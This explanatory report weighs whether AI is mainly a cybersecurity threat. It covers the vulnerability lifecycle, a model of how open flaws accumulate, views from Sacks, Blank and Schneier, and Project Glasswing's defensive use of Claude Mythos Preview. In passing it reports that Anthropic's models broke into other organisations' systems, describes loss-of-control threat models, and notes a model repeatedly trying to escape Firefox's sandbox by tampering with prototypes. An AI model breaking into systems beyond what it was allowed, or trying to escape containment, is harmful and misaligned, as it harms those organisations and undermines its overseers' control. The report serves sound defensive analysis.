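# Is AI Mainly a Cybersecurity Threat, and Would Hardening Software Prevent a Catastrophe?

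## Software flaws, patches and catastrophic risk

In 2026, frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, became able to find flaws in widely used software and use them to break in with little human help. The best-known example is Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April and gave first to selected defenders. Some officials and executives, including David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised the White House on AI, concluded that hacking is the main real danger of current AI, and that the same models are the remedy because they can find and fix flaws before attackers reach them. Judging either conclusion requires knowing how flaws arise, who removes them, and what counts as a catastrophe.

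### The life of a flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make the software do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability.

Suppose a small company sells a program that hospitals use to receive scanned documents. In 2012, one of its programmers reserves memory for a document title of 200 characters but forgets to check that titles fit. This causes no problems because the hospitals' own scanners never send titles longer than 80 characters. In 2019, a colleague connects the same code to the internet so that outside clinics can send documents too. This makes the missing check a vulnerability, because a stranger can now send a title of 5,000 characters. The extra characters overwrite neighbouring memory, possibly including the record of which instruction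 to run next.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a flaw in FFmpeg, a software library that nearly every major video service relies on. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a reworking of the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Every human reviewer and automatic testing tool missed it until Anthropic's model found it sixteen years later.

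CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from a Carnegie Mellon University centre that handles vulnerability reports, describes six phases in the handling of an honestly reported flaw, from discovery to repair. In the discovery phase, a security researcher might feed the hospital program random documents until it crashes. The flaw is then a zero-day, meaning that no fix for it exists. A crash is not yet an exploit. To take over the machine, someone has to arrange the surplus characters so that they do something useful when they land in memory, and with some flaws nobody manages it. Carlini and colleagues thought that the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. An honest finder may build an exploit anyway to prove that the problem is real, while a criminal would build one and tell nobody.

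Next the finder, or someone acting for them, reports the flaw to the vendor, the company that makes the program. If the vendor does not answer, or if several companies have copied the same code, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can help. Whoever reports the flaw often sets a date after which they will publish the details regardless, to press the vendor to act. Anthropic allows at most 90 days plus a further 45.

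The vendor then has to validate the report and rank it against the others it has received. This takes skilled people, and finding flaws faster gives them more work. Anthropic hired security contractors to check each of its model's reports by hand before sending it, to avoid overwhelming the people who maintain the code.

The next step is remediation, in which the vendor's programmers write and test a patch. In the hospital program, this might be a single line that rejects any title over 200 characters. Once the reporter confirms that the patch works, the vendor releases it with a public notice. Anyone can then compare the old and new versions of the program, see the added line and work out what was wrong, so users have to install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and its installation on the machines that need it. Attackers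 used to need weeks to turn a newly disclosed flaw into an exploit. Mythos Preview can do it in hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

The last phase is deployment, which falls to people who had no part in the earlier phases. In CERT/CC's table of roles, only the deployer, here each hospital, installs the fix. (Where a vendor runs the program on its own servers, or updates its customers' machines automatically, the vendor installs it instead.) Hospitals have reasons to be slow. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, listed the usual ones in the Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI*, an essay written before the 2026 models. The security staff may have forgotten that the machine exists. The manufacturer may have gone out of business. Regulations may make updates difficult, as they do for medical devices. And a new version needs testing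 with all the other systems it works with, which may need updates of their own. Newman also cites a report from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which sometimes had to issue subpoenas to learn who owned a vulnerable infrastructure system. Owners repaired fewer than half of the problems the agency detected within the same year.

Patching is one form of hardening, which means making software harder to break into. Engineers can also rewrite code in safer programming languages, prove mathematically that it meets its specification, or isolate it so that an intruder who gets in can reach little else. But some intruders do not need a flaw in the code. Newman notes that in 2017 anyone on the internet could open a sensitive application of Equifax, a credit-reporting company, by typing "admin" as both username and password. Patching the hospital program would also not stop a clerk from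 giving a password to a convincing caller.

### Why one search serves attackers and defenders

The researcher and the criminal in the hospital example are both looking for an input that makes the program misbehave, and their work differs only once they have it. Any tool that speeds up the search helps both of them, so a developer cannot easily build a model that is good only at defense. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack, and that general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy made it better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities.

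Developers also cannot simply block every request that touches on hacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, points out that such blocks hinder defenders too (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Attackers can also avoid the blocks by using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, so the developer cannot cut off access.

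The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. An attacker needs only one flaw on one unpatched machine, whereas defending the hospital program requires the finder, the vendor and every hospital to do their parts. The vendor does have the source code, however, and can search it for flaws before selling the program, when repairs are cheapest. Newman observed that an ideal defender would leave no vulnerabilities for even an ideal attacker to exploit, but worried that real defenders do not keep up.

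Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage eventually, after a transition that "may be tumultuous". They cite the precedent of fuzzers, tools that feed a program random inputs, much as the researcher did with the hospital program. When fuzzers were first used on a large scale, people feared that attackers would use them to find flaws faster, and attackers did. Today defenders routinely use fuzzers to secure important open-source software. The precedent is fair, though it comes from the company that built the model. It also fits new code better than old code, because the long-run advantage they expect comes largely from fixing bugs "before new code ever ships", and much of the world, including hospitals, runs on code that shipped years ago.

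Bengio and colleagues leave open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. They add that defenders have a disadvantage unrelated to finding flaws. Operators of critical systems hesitate to adopt AI security tools because there is no standard way to check the tools' quality, while attackers can use any tool that works.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Lawmakers, companies and scholars define catastrophic risk very differently. California defined it in September 2025 in Senate Bill 53, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. Under that law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help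 with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. An attack on a power grid therefore seems to fall outside the definition if a criminal closely supervises the model throughout, however great the damage.

OpenAI has used two thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with the California law, refers to the same 50 deaths and $1 billion. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's scheme for managing the gravest dangers, defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković set the bar higher still, reserving the term "global catastrophe" for events that cause roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion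 of damage, according to a review of *Global Catastrophic Risks* by Baum (2009).

The spread between these thresholds matters a lot for cyberattacks, which tend to cause financial damage before they kill anyone. An attack that destroyed $10 billion of property and killed nobody would be ten times California's financial threshold. It would still fall far short of the threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*, and would be a thousandth of the loss that Bostrom and Ćirković had in mind.

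In the following chapters, catastrophic risk means the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting collapse of essential systems, or permanent loss of human control. This definition has no numerical threshold, which is a weakness. But a threshold of $1 billion would include attacks that were only very expensive, and counting only deaths and dollars would miss cases where people could no longer correct the machines they depend on.

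### Hacking among the other risks

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

Malicious use of AI includes scams, blackmail, fake intimate images, manipulation of beliefs, cyberattacks, and help with biological and chemical weapons. The evidence on weapons is harder to interpret than the evidence on hacking. In one study, a recent model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. But an attacker still needs materials, equipment and a laboratory, and Bengio and colleagues could not tell how much of an obstacle these remain.

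Malfunctions are failures of the AI system itself. Many are everyday reliability problems, such as invented facts, faulty code and bad advice. A much more serious malfunction is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. To cause this, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that allowed it to do so. The tendency could come from misalignment, in which a system pursues its task or goals in ways its developers and users did not intend.

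Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control, and experts disagree widely about whether it will ever happen. Their evidence ends before December 2025. In September 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had now occurred together in a real system. The panel did not predict severe loss of control.

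Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through society and require no attack or malfunction. Bengio and colleagues discuss two, the effects on jobs and on human autonomy. Autonomy can suffer, for example, when people who rely on AI stop thinking critically about its answers.

Cyberattacks are one of eight risks on this list, and one of four in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, along with weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Being listed does not show how large a risk is, and one of the eight could be much larger than the other seven. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on cybersecurity vulnerabilities robust, but for risks that depend on future capabilities they had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Hacking is therefore one of the best-documented dangers, but this does not show that it is the worst.

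### Four claims

People who call AI a cybersecurity problem may mean any of several things, and the cases in the following chapters test four of them.

The most sweeping claim is that hacking is the only serious danger from AI. It would be false if AI posed even one other danger as serious, such as engineered disease or a system that escapes control.

The urgency claim, which is more modest, is that hacking is the most pressing danger now. Someone who believes a pandemic would be far worse can still accept this claim, because the attacks have already begun and the pandemic may never come. Testing it requires comparing dangers by how soon they would arrive, how likely they are, and how much harm they would do.

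According to the tractability claim, hacking is the danger that people can do the most about. Software has known owners and a working system for reporting and repairing flaws, and a patch either closes a hole or doesn't. The claim could be true even if hacking were a minor danger, so it would be a good reason to spend money on security but not to stop worrying about other dangers.

The remedy claim is that hardening code removes most of the danger. It does not follow from the other three claims. Even if hacking were the only serious danger, the most pressing and the easiest to reduce, hardening could still fall short if hospitals did not install patches or intruders used stolen passwords. "The danger" could also mean either the danger from cyberattacks or the danger from AI as a whole, and repairs that greatly reduced the first might do little about the second.

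## David Sacks's argument that the bugs are already in the code

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026 and now co-chairs President Trump's council of outside advisers on science and technology. On April 30 he posted his view of AI hacking on X, which ANI's *AI is changing cyber offense and defense* (2026) reports at length. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, had just announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks. Sacks took this as a sign that Mythos Preview was the first of many such models rather than a "doomsday device".

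With the links between his remarks filled in, the argument runs like this:

1. AI models find flaws in software but do not create them. In his words, "The bugs are already in the code."
2. Once someone has found a flaw, the software's owner can patch it, and the patch makes the system harder to break into.
3. All frontier models, including Chinese ones, will have these abilities within about six months, so attackers will get them too.
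4. Defenders can get them earlier, if the people who control access move quickly.

Sacks concluded that the world would go through a "big upgrade cycle" and then probably reach a new equilibrium between AI-powered offence and defence.

He took the threat from hacking seriously. In June, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he put Mythos Preview "at the level of a cyber weapon", and in his April post he stressed that defenders needed access soon because China was advancing. He did not say that defenders would win. An equilibrium could still include criminals breaking into every hospital once a year, as long as the rate stayed constant. Nor did he say that patching would help against engineered diseases or AI systems that escape control. Of the four claims in the previous chapter, his position comes closest to the urgency claim, combined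 with a remedy claim that covers only cyberattacks.

Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, shares Sacks's diagnosis. He told a conference in September that AI had not created new problems but had "dragged to the surface" ones that had been latent for decades. *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says* (Starks, 2026) reports that he blamed long neglect of basic security. In August, more than 100 companies signed an open letter that described a narrow "defenders' window" before AI-powered attacks grow more sophisticated, according to *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026). The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and some of them sell the models that defenders would use.

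The claim that models only find flaws fits the FFmpeg case, in which the vulnerability was far older than the model that found it. But a flaw that nobody can find poses little danger. A model can make it dangerous, without changing any code, by letting people who mean harm find it easily. Sacks also compared automated hacking with automated coding, but models that write software introduce new flaws, which is a problem for his argument that the bugs are already in the code.

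### Fears beyond hacking

Sacks has been much more dismissive of other fears about AI. In June he told Fox Business that there was "very little evidence" of an imminent catastrophe that required government intervention, but said he was open to evidence. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "I think this is becoming a panic," Sacks told CBS News (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Two days later he blamed advocacy campaigns and media coverage, which he said were following a "fear-mongering playbook" (Rozen, *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by ‘fear-mongering playbook’*, 2026).

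By then Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its own models broke into other organisations' systems. These incidents are the kind of evidence Sacks had said he was open to, though they do not show that a catastrophe is near. His argument about bugs explains how the models could get in, but not why they tried to.

For the wider dangers, Sacks proposes instead to hold developers liable for their products. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development and wanted an antitrust exemption so that companies could coordinate it. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports Sacks's reply that the companies were free to slow down without asking for anything in return. He argued that product liability and market pressure already discipline them. *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that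 he told a Politico event in Washington that no new regulation was needed, although two days earlier he had told Bloomberg that independent audits and some transparency standards would be a good idea.

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harms it could pay for. It works less well for the harms the critics fear most, because once the damages are enough to bankrupt the company, further deaths don't increase what it pays.

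### Huang and Andreessen Horowitz

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is as impatient as Sacks with talk of catastrophe, but in September he took the cyber threat less seriously than Sacks does. He told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products, and asked, "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*). Companies that sell AI security tools do profit from alarm, but that doesn't settle whether the flaws exist. Anyone can check a flaw like the one in FFmpeg by looking at the code.

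In October Huang sounded stricter. He told Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wants ‘no incidents’ of AI cybersecurity*, that society should accept no cyber incidents caused by AI, and that better containment and monitoring of AI agents would have prevented all of those so far. He compared agents to early web pages, which could infect a visitor's computer. Browsers solved much of that problem by isolating each page from the rest of the machine, and Huang wants to isolate agents in containers in the same way.

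Sacks wants to strengthen the software that an attacker would break into, while Huang wants to contain the agent that might break in. Containment could work well when a company's own agent misbehaves, but it does nothing about a criminal who runs an open-weight model and has no wish to contain it.

Huang also has a lot of money at stake. Bomey says Nvidia sells more chips if AI keeps growing with few restrictions, and Nolan adds that Huang's promotion of open-weight models in Europe benefits Nvidia because the buyers still need its hardware. Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI competes with those models, has warned that they will cause a "tidal wave" of cybersecurity problems. Each man's view of the danger favours his own company's products, which is a reason to check their claims against other evidence but does not make either of them wrong.

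The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has been more alarmed about hacking than Huang. In September, Martin Casado, one of its general partners, drew a comparison with the worms of the early internet, programs that copied themselves from machine to machine. That autumn, his colleagues de la Garza and Lackey (2026) told the firm's portfolio companies in *Patch or Die* that people were finding and exploiting flaws at an unprecedented rate. They suggested that companies consider doubling the share of technology spending that goes to security (about 10% on average), delaying new products until every vulnerability has a patch, and switching off neglected old systems.

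Lackey (2026), in *The Dream of the 1990s Is Alive Again in Cybersecurity*, recalled that security teams in the 1990s and early 2000s dealt with devastating flaws in essential software week after week. In 2002 alone, serious flaws appeared in four of the programs on which much of the internet depended. Lackey called the return of that pace "actually good news". The precedent shows that the internet can survive a long run of severe flaws. But the people exploiting them in 2002 had to do the skilled work themselves, and far fewer essential services depended on the internet.

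The firm's writers disagree with Sacks about the remedy. In *Defense in Depth, Rebuilt for Machine Speed*, Ezra and Zhang (2026) argue that turning a bug into an exploit has become cheap while patching has not become faster, and that the gap "won't close by patching harder". In October, attackers began trying to exploit two critical bugs in PHP, a programming language used across much of the web, four days before they became public. Ezra and Zhang therefore want products to protect systems that cannot be patched quickly. As investors, they have an obvious interest here too, and their essay presents the problem as six "generational opportunities".

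### A stock of flaws

A small calculation helps in judging Sacks's equilibrium. All the numbers in it are illustrative.

Let V be the number of open flaws in some body of software. Programmers add *a* new flaws each month. Defenders fix open flaws at a rate *r*, where fixing a flaw includes finding it, writing the patch and installing it. The stock then changes at the rate

dV/dt = a − rV

Suppose there are 1,000 open flaws, 20 new ones a month and a fix rate of 0.10 a month. At first defenders remove about 100 flaws a month and programmers add only 20, so the stock falls. But as it falls, there are fewer flaws left to fix. When V reaches 200, defenders remove 20 a month, exactly as many as arrive, and the stock stops changing. In general it settles at a/r. Starting from V₀ flaws, the number after t months is

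V(t) = a/r + (V₀ − a/r)e^(−rt)

which gives about 441 flaws after one year and 273 after two.

This is the pattern Sacks predicted, a burst of repairs followed by a steady state. However, the equation produces steady states for all positive values of *a* and *r*, some of them very bad. Knowing that a steady state will come is of little use to a hospital unless it also knows how many flaws will remain and who will find them.

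Suppose attackers find each open flaw at a rate *q* of 0.02 a month, a fifth of the defenders' rate *r*. The chance that attackers find a given flaw before defenders fix it is q/(q + r) = 0.02/0.12, or one in six. Once the number of open flaws has levelled off, attackers find 40 of each year's 240 new flaws in time to use them.

| Illustrative case | New flaws a month (a) | Fix rate (r) | Attackers' rate (q) | Open flaws once settled | Share attackers reach first | Flaws they reach first each year |
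|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 200 | 1 in 6 | 40 |
| AI-written code doubles new flaws | 40 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 400 | 1 in 6 | 80 |
| New flaws and fix rate both double | 40 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 200 | 1 in 11 | 44 |
| Attackers become eight times faster | 20 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 200 | 62% | 148 |

If AI-written code doubles the number of new flaws, the stock still falls at first, to about 581 after a year. It then settles at 400 instead of 200, and attackers reach twice as many flaws before defenders fix them. New flaws could double because models write worse code than people do, or because they write much more code. Defenders would have to double their fix rate to bring the stock back to 200.

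Programmers could also use models to check code before releasing it, which would lower *a*. If only 5 new flaws a month got through, the stock would settle at 50. Carlini and colleagues' hope for a long-run defensive advantage depends on this kind of checking, which is probably the best argument for Sacks's view.

In the same calculation, giving defenders access first, as Anthropic has tried to do through Project Glasswing, greatly reduces the number of old flaws that attackers reach. Without a head start, attackers would reach about 167 of the original 1,000 flaws before defenders fix them. If defenders have the models for six months while attackers find nothing, defenders fix 451 of those flaws, and attackers later reach only about 92 of the rest. The benefit is limited to old flaws because neither side has a head start on flaws that programmers write after the six months.

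### What limits the fix rate

In the starting case, a flaw stays open for 10 months on average. Suppose finding it takes six months, writing and testing the patch takes one, and installing the patch takes three. If AI cuts the search to two weeks, the average falls to 4.5 months and the stock of open flaws settles at 90. If AI also makes writing and testing the patch instantaneous, the stock settles at 70. However good the models become, the stock cannot fall below 60 while installation takes three months.

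Reality may be worse than this, because a model that finds thousands of flaws also creates a backlog for the people who check and repair them. In March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, three prominent security specialists were warning that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*). The equation also leaves out the fact that published patches help attackers.

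Installing patches faster has its own risks. In November 2026, a series of outages in the United States halted flights and disrupted major communications and banking systems. Trump administration officials found no evidence of cyberattacks. Starks (2026) reports in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* that the officials repeatedly pointed to patching as a cause, though they did not say that AI had found the flaws. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees, did link the outages to patches for flaws found by AI. Warner said that companies and agencies faced pressure to patch flaws immediately, "often all at once", on systems that were not built for that pace.

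The link to AI is plausible but not established, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called the incidents unrelated to one another. If Warner is right, the outages are a side effect of the upgrade cycle. Himes accepted that faster patching might cause more frequent outages, but called the pace "vital". But an operator whose last update grounded aircraft may test the next one for longer, which would lower the fix rate.

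### Blank's objection that offence keeps growing

In *Anthropic Mythos*, the Silicon Valley entrepreneur Steve Blank doubts that defenders will have a stable equilibrium to return to. He compares the new models with Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures, which revealed how governments hack. Institutions absorbed that single shock over a decade, but AI models keep getting more capable, so a defender who responds once and then stops will fall behind again. Blank argues that defenders using traditional tools must keep raising their investment as fast as offensive capabilities grow.

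He says the side that adopts AI faster gains an advantage that doubles every four months, so a response that would be adequate today would be eight times too slow in a year and sixty-four times too slow in two. If the rate at which attackers find flaws in the calculation above also doubled every four months, it would rise from 0.02 to 0.16 in a year. With the fix rate unchanged, attackers would then find 62% of new flaws before they were fixed, and 93% a year later.

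Yet the number of open flaws would still settle at 200, because *q* does not appear in the equation for V. Sacks and Blank could therefore both be right, with the number of flaws levelling off while the danger from them does not. But Sacks spoke of an equilibrium between offence and defence, so his argument depends on whether defenders reach the flaws before attackers do, and a stable number of flaws does not show that they will.

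Sacks's side can reasonably answer that the models that help attackers search also help defenders search and write patches, so *r* should grow along with *q*. If both rates became eight times higher, attackers would still find only one flaw in six before defenders did, and the stock would settle at 25. Blank also states his doubling time without deriving it. He expects, or at least hopes, that the next generation of AI defence tools "will create a new equilibrium".

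The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether defenders can fix flaws fast enough to keep up. To match an eightfold increase in the attackers' rate, they would have to cut the average life of a flaw from 10 months to about five weeks. To match a sixty-fourfold increase, they would have to cut it to about five days. Attackers can speed up by buying access to a better model, whereas a defender may also need a manufacturer to respond and a hospital to approve the downtime. Cairncross shares Sacks's diagnosis but sounded more like Blank on this point. He called the race "an exponential equation" and said that a side that falls behind finds it much harder to catch up.

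Blank thinks the gap will be widest among organisations that rarely patch anything, such as county water utilities, regional hospitals, school districts and small-town electric cooperatives. He expects many of them to stay unpatched for years. He wants governments and companies to measure the time between identifying a change to each important system and having it installed and working. These measurements would test Sacks's prediction better than counting the flaws that models find.

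### Schneier's distinction between systems

Two days before Sacks's post, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argued in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* that no single answer applies to all software. They did not expect hacking AI to give attackers or defenders a permanent advantage. In their view, the answer depends on whether people can patch a system and whether they can verify that a suspected flaw is real.

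Flaws in phones, web browsers and major internet services are relatively easy to verify and patch. Industrial equipment and internet-connected appliances often have flaws that are easy to find and verify but difficult or impossible to patch. Large cloud systems can consist of thousands of interacting services, so a model may report many apparent flaws in the code that engineers struggle to reproduce. Schneier and Raghavan suggest having AI agents repeatedly test exploits against a real copy of such a system until only the true flaws remain.

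An average fix rate hides these differences. Suppose that half of the 1,000 flaws are in phones and browsers, with a fix rate of 0.50 a month, and half are in industrial equipment, with a fix rate of 0.01. Each group gains 10 new flaws a month. After a year, the phones and browsers have 21 open flaws, close to their equilibrium of 20, and attackers reach only one in 26 new flaws before the fix. The industrial equipment has 557, more than it started with, and is heading for an equilibrium of 1,000. That equilibrium would offer little reassurance, because attackers reach two out of three of the equipment's new flaws before the fix.

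Schneier and Raghavan recommend putting equipment that nobody can patch behind a restrictive firewall that its owner updates constantly. The flaws remain but are harder to reach. If the firewall cut the rate at which attackers find usable flaws in the industrial equipment to a tenth of its previous level, they would find one in six of those flaws before the fix, the same share as in the starting case.

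Sacks could accept all of this, since an upgrade cycle can include firewalls and replacement machines as well as patches. The security experts in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) also think that familiar security measures and policy choices can largely control the risks. Like Sacks, Schneier and Raghavan expect the advantage to go to defence, "eventually, probably", though perhaps after a few years of constant hacks.

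But during those years, the systems that matter most for a catastrophe would be the most at risk. A browser flaw that affects a billion people can be fixed within weeks. Electrical transformers and industrial controllers take much longer to fix, and an attack that disabled enough of them could cut off power or water. A model can find the flaws in a small utility's equipment, but the utility still has to buy a firewall and find someone to maintain it.

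## Project Glasswing: giving defenders the model first

Sacks's case for an orderly upgrade depends on defenders getting the new models before attackers do. Anthropic had already tried to arrange this three weeks before his post. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in important software.

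### Who got access

Anthropic explained its decision in the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people, other developers would soon have similar models, and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that would reliably block dangerous uses. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. The model had also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user's account.

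Anthropic's eleven launch partners were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip and network companies Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, also got access. They could use the model to search their own systems and open-source software, and the partners were to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) they fed into the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source organisations.

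On June 2 the project added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The expansion reached some of the sectors that worried Blank, but most of the partners are very different from a county water utility, whose failure would affect far fewer people.

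A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. It passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Glasswing members got Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* reports that the Trump administration then shut off access to Mythos 5, and later allowed Anthropic to restore it to a limited group of government-approved organisations.

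ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that Anthropic opened Mythos 5 to more defenders in August. Anthropic also set up a fund of $35 million in usage credits for organisations that help open-source projects. According to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the fund's purposes include patching known flaws in widely used projects. Since October 6, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models, with fewer blocks on hacking-related requests. Glasswing members move to a level called Specialized Access.

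### How a model searches code

The model works inside a harness, a program that gives it instructions and tools and collects its results. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes the harness Mozilla built for its web browser, Firefox. This harness starts many temporary virtual machines and assigns each a single file of Firefox's code. The basic instruction is that there is a bug in this part of the code, and the model should find it and build a test case.

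The model reads the code and guesses where it could fail. It then writes an input that should cause the failure and runs the program on it. If the program crashes, or a memory checker reports that the program touched memory it should not have, the guess was probably right. If nothing happens, the model can revise or drop the guess.

Running the code made a big difference. When Mozilla tried earlier models that only read the code, it got too many false alarms for the approach to be practical. A false report takes almost no effort to produce, but an engineer may need hours to refute it. If a report comes with a crash that the engineer can reproduce, they can confirm the bug quickly. Running the code works best for finding memory errors, because the checker detects them automatically. A missing permission check may not crash anything, so finding one requires knowing what the software was supposed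 to allow.

People do much of the remaining work. At Mozilla, they remove duplicates, rank the bugs by severity, write and review patches, test them and prepare the release. For flaws in open-source software, Anthropic or its contractors reproduce the problem, reassess its severity and check whether a fix already exists before writing to the project's maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

### Ten thousand flaws

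Anthropic published the first results on May 22 in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had found 400 of them, along with 1,600 less serious bugs.

Anthropic did not publish how many of the 10,000 the partners had verified or patched. It did give those numbers for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects:

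| Stage | Flaws of high or critical severity |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real, and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

(The 530 reports include some that Anthropic sent without checking them first, because the maintainers had asked for them directly.)

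Reviewers confirmed that a flaw existed in 91% of the findings they checked, but agreed with the model that it was serious in only 62%. If the unchecked findings hold up equally well, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Maintainers had patched about 2% of that number.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the maintainers, because they had not yet heard about most of the flaws, and many of the reports they had received were recent. Some may also have fixed flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic acknowledged that the low number also reflected a real problem. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws.

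Fixing flaws became the bottleneck because Anthropic could run more copies of the model to find them, but could not add more people who knew each project's code. Patching is easier for companies that fix their own code. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own software. Anthropic does not say how serious those flaws were. By June, many Glasswing partners were also using Mythos Preview to write patches, which speeds up one of the steps after a flaw is found.

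### Firefox and the idea of a finite supply

Firefox is a demanding test of the model because Mozilla had spent years making it hard to attack. The browser runs each website in a sandbox, a restricted process meant to contain an intruder. Mozilla also tested the browser with fuzzers, had an internal team attack it, and paid outsiders for reporting flaws.

Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox during 2025. Early in 2026, a search with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. An early version of Mythos Preview then led to 271 fixes in Firefox 150, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Mozilla had also improved its harness over the same months, so the better model does not explain the whole increase.

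Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, meaning ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. It rated 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla published a sample of the reports, which includes a 15-year-old bug in the code for captions on web forms and a 20-year-old bug in the code that converts documents from one format to another. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs from all sources in April, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

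Mozilla rates bugs by their symptoms and usually does not build exploits, because it would rather spend the time finding and fixing more bugs. A high rating therefore does not mean that Mozilla had a working attack. An attacker would usually need to combine several bugs, with one to run code inside the sandbox and another to get out of it.

The model also failed to escape the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, a method that had worked for human researchers. Prototypes are shared templates from which objects in the browser's JavaScript code inherit their behaviour. Instead of fixing each such bug separately, Mozilla had changed the design so that nobody could alter the prototypes, which blocked the whole family of attacks, including some that nobody had thought of yet. Mozilla saw in its logs that the model tried this route many times and that the change stopped it.

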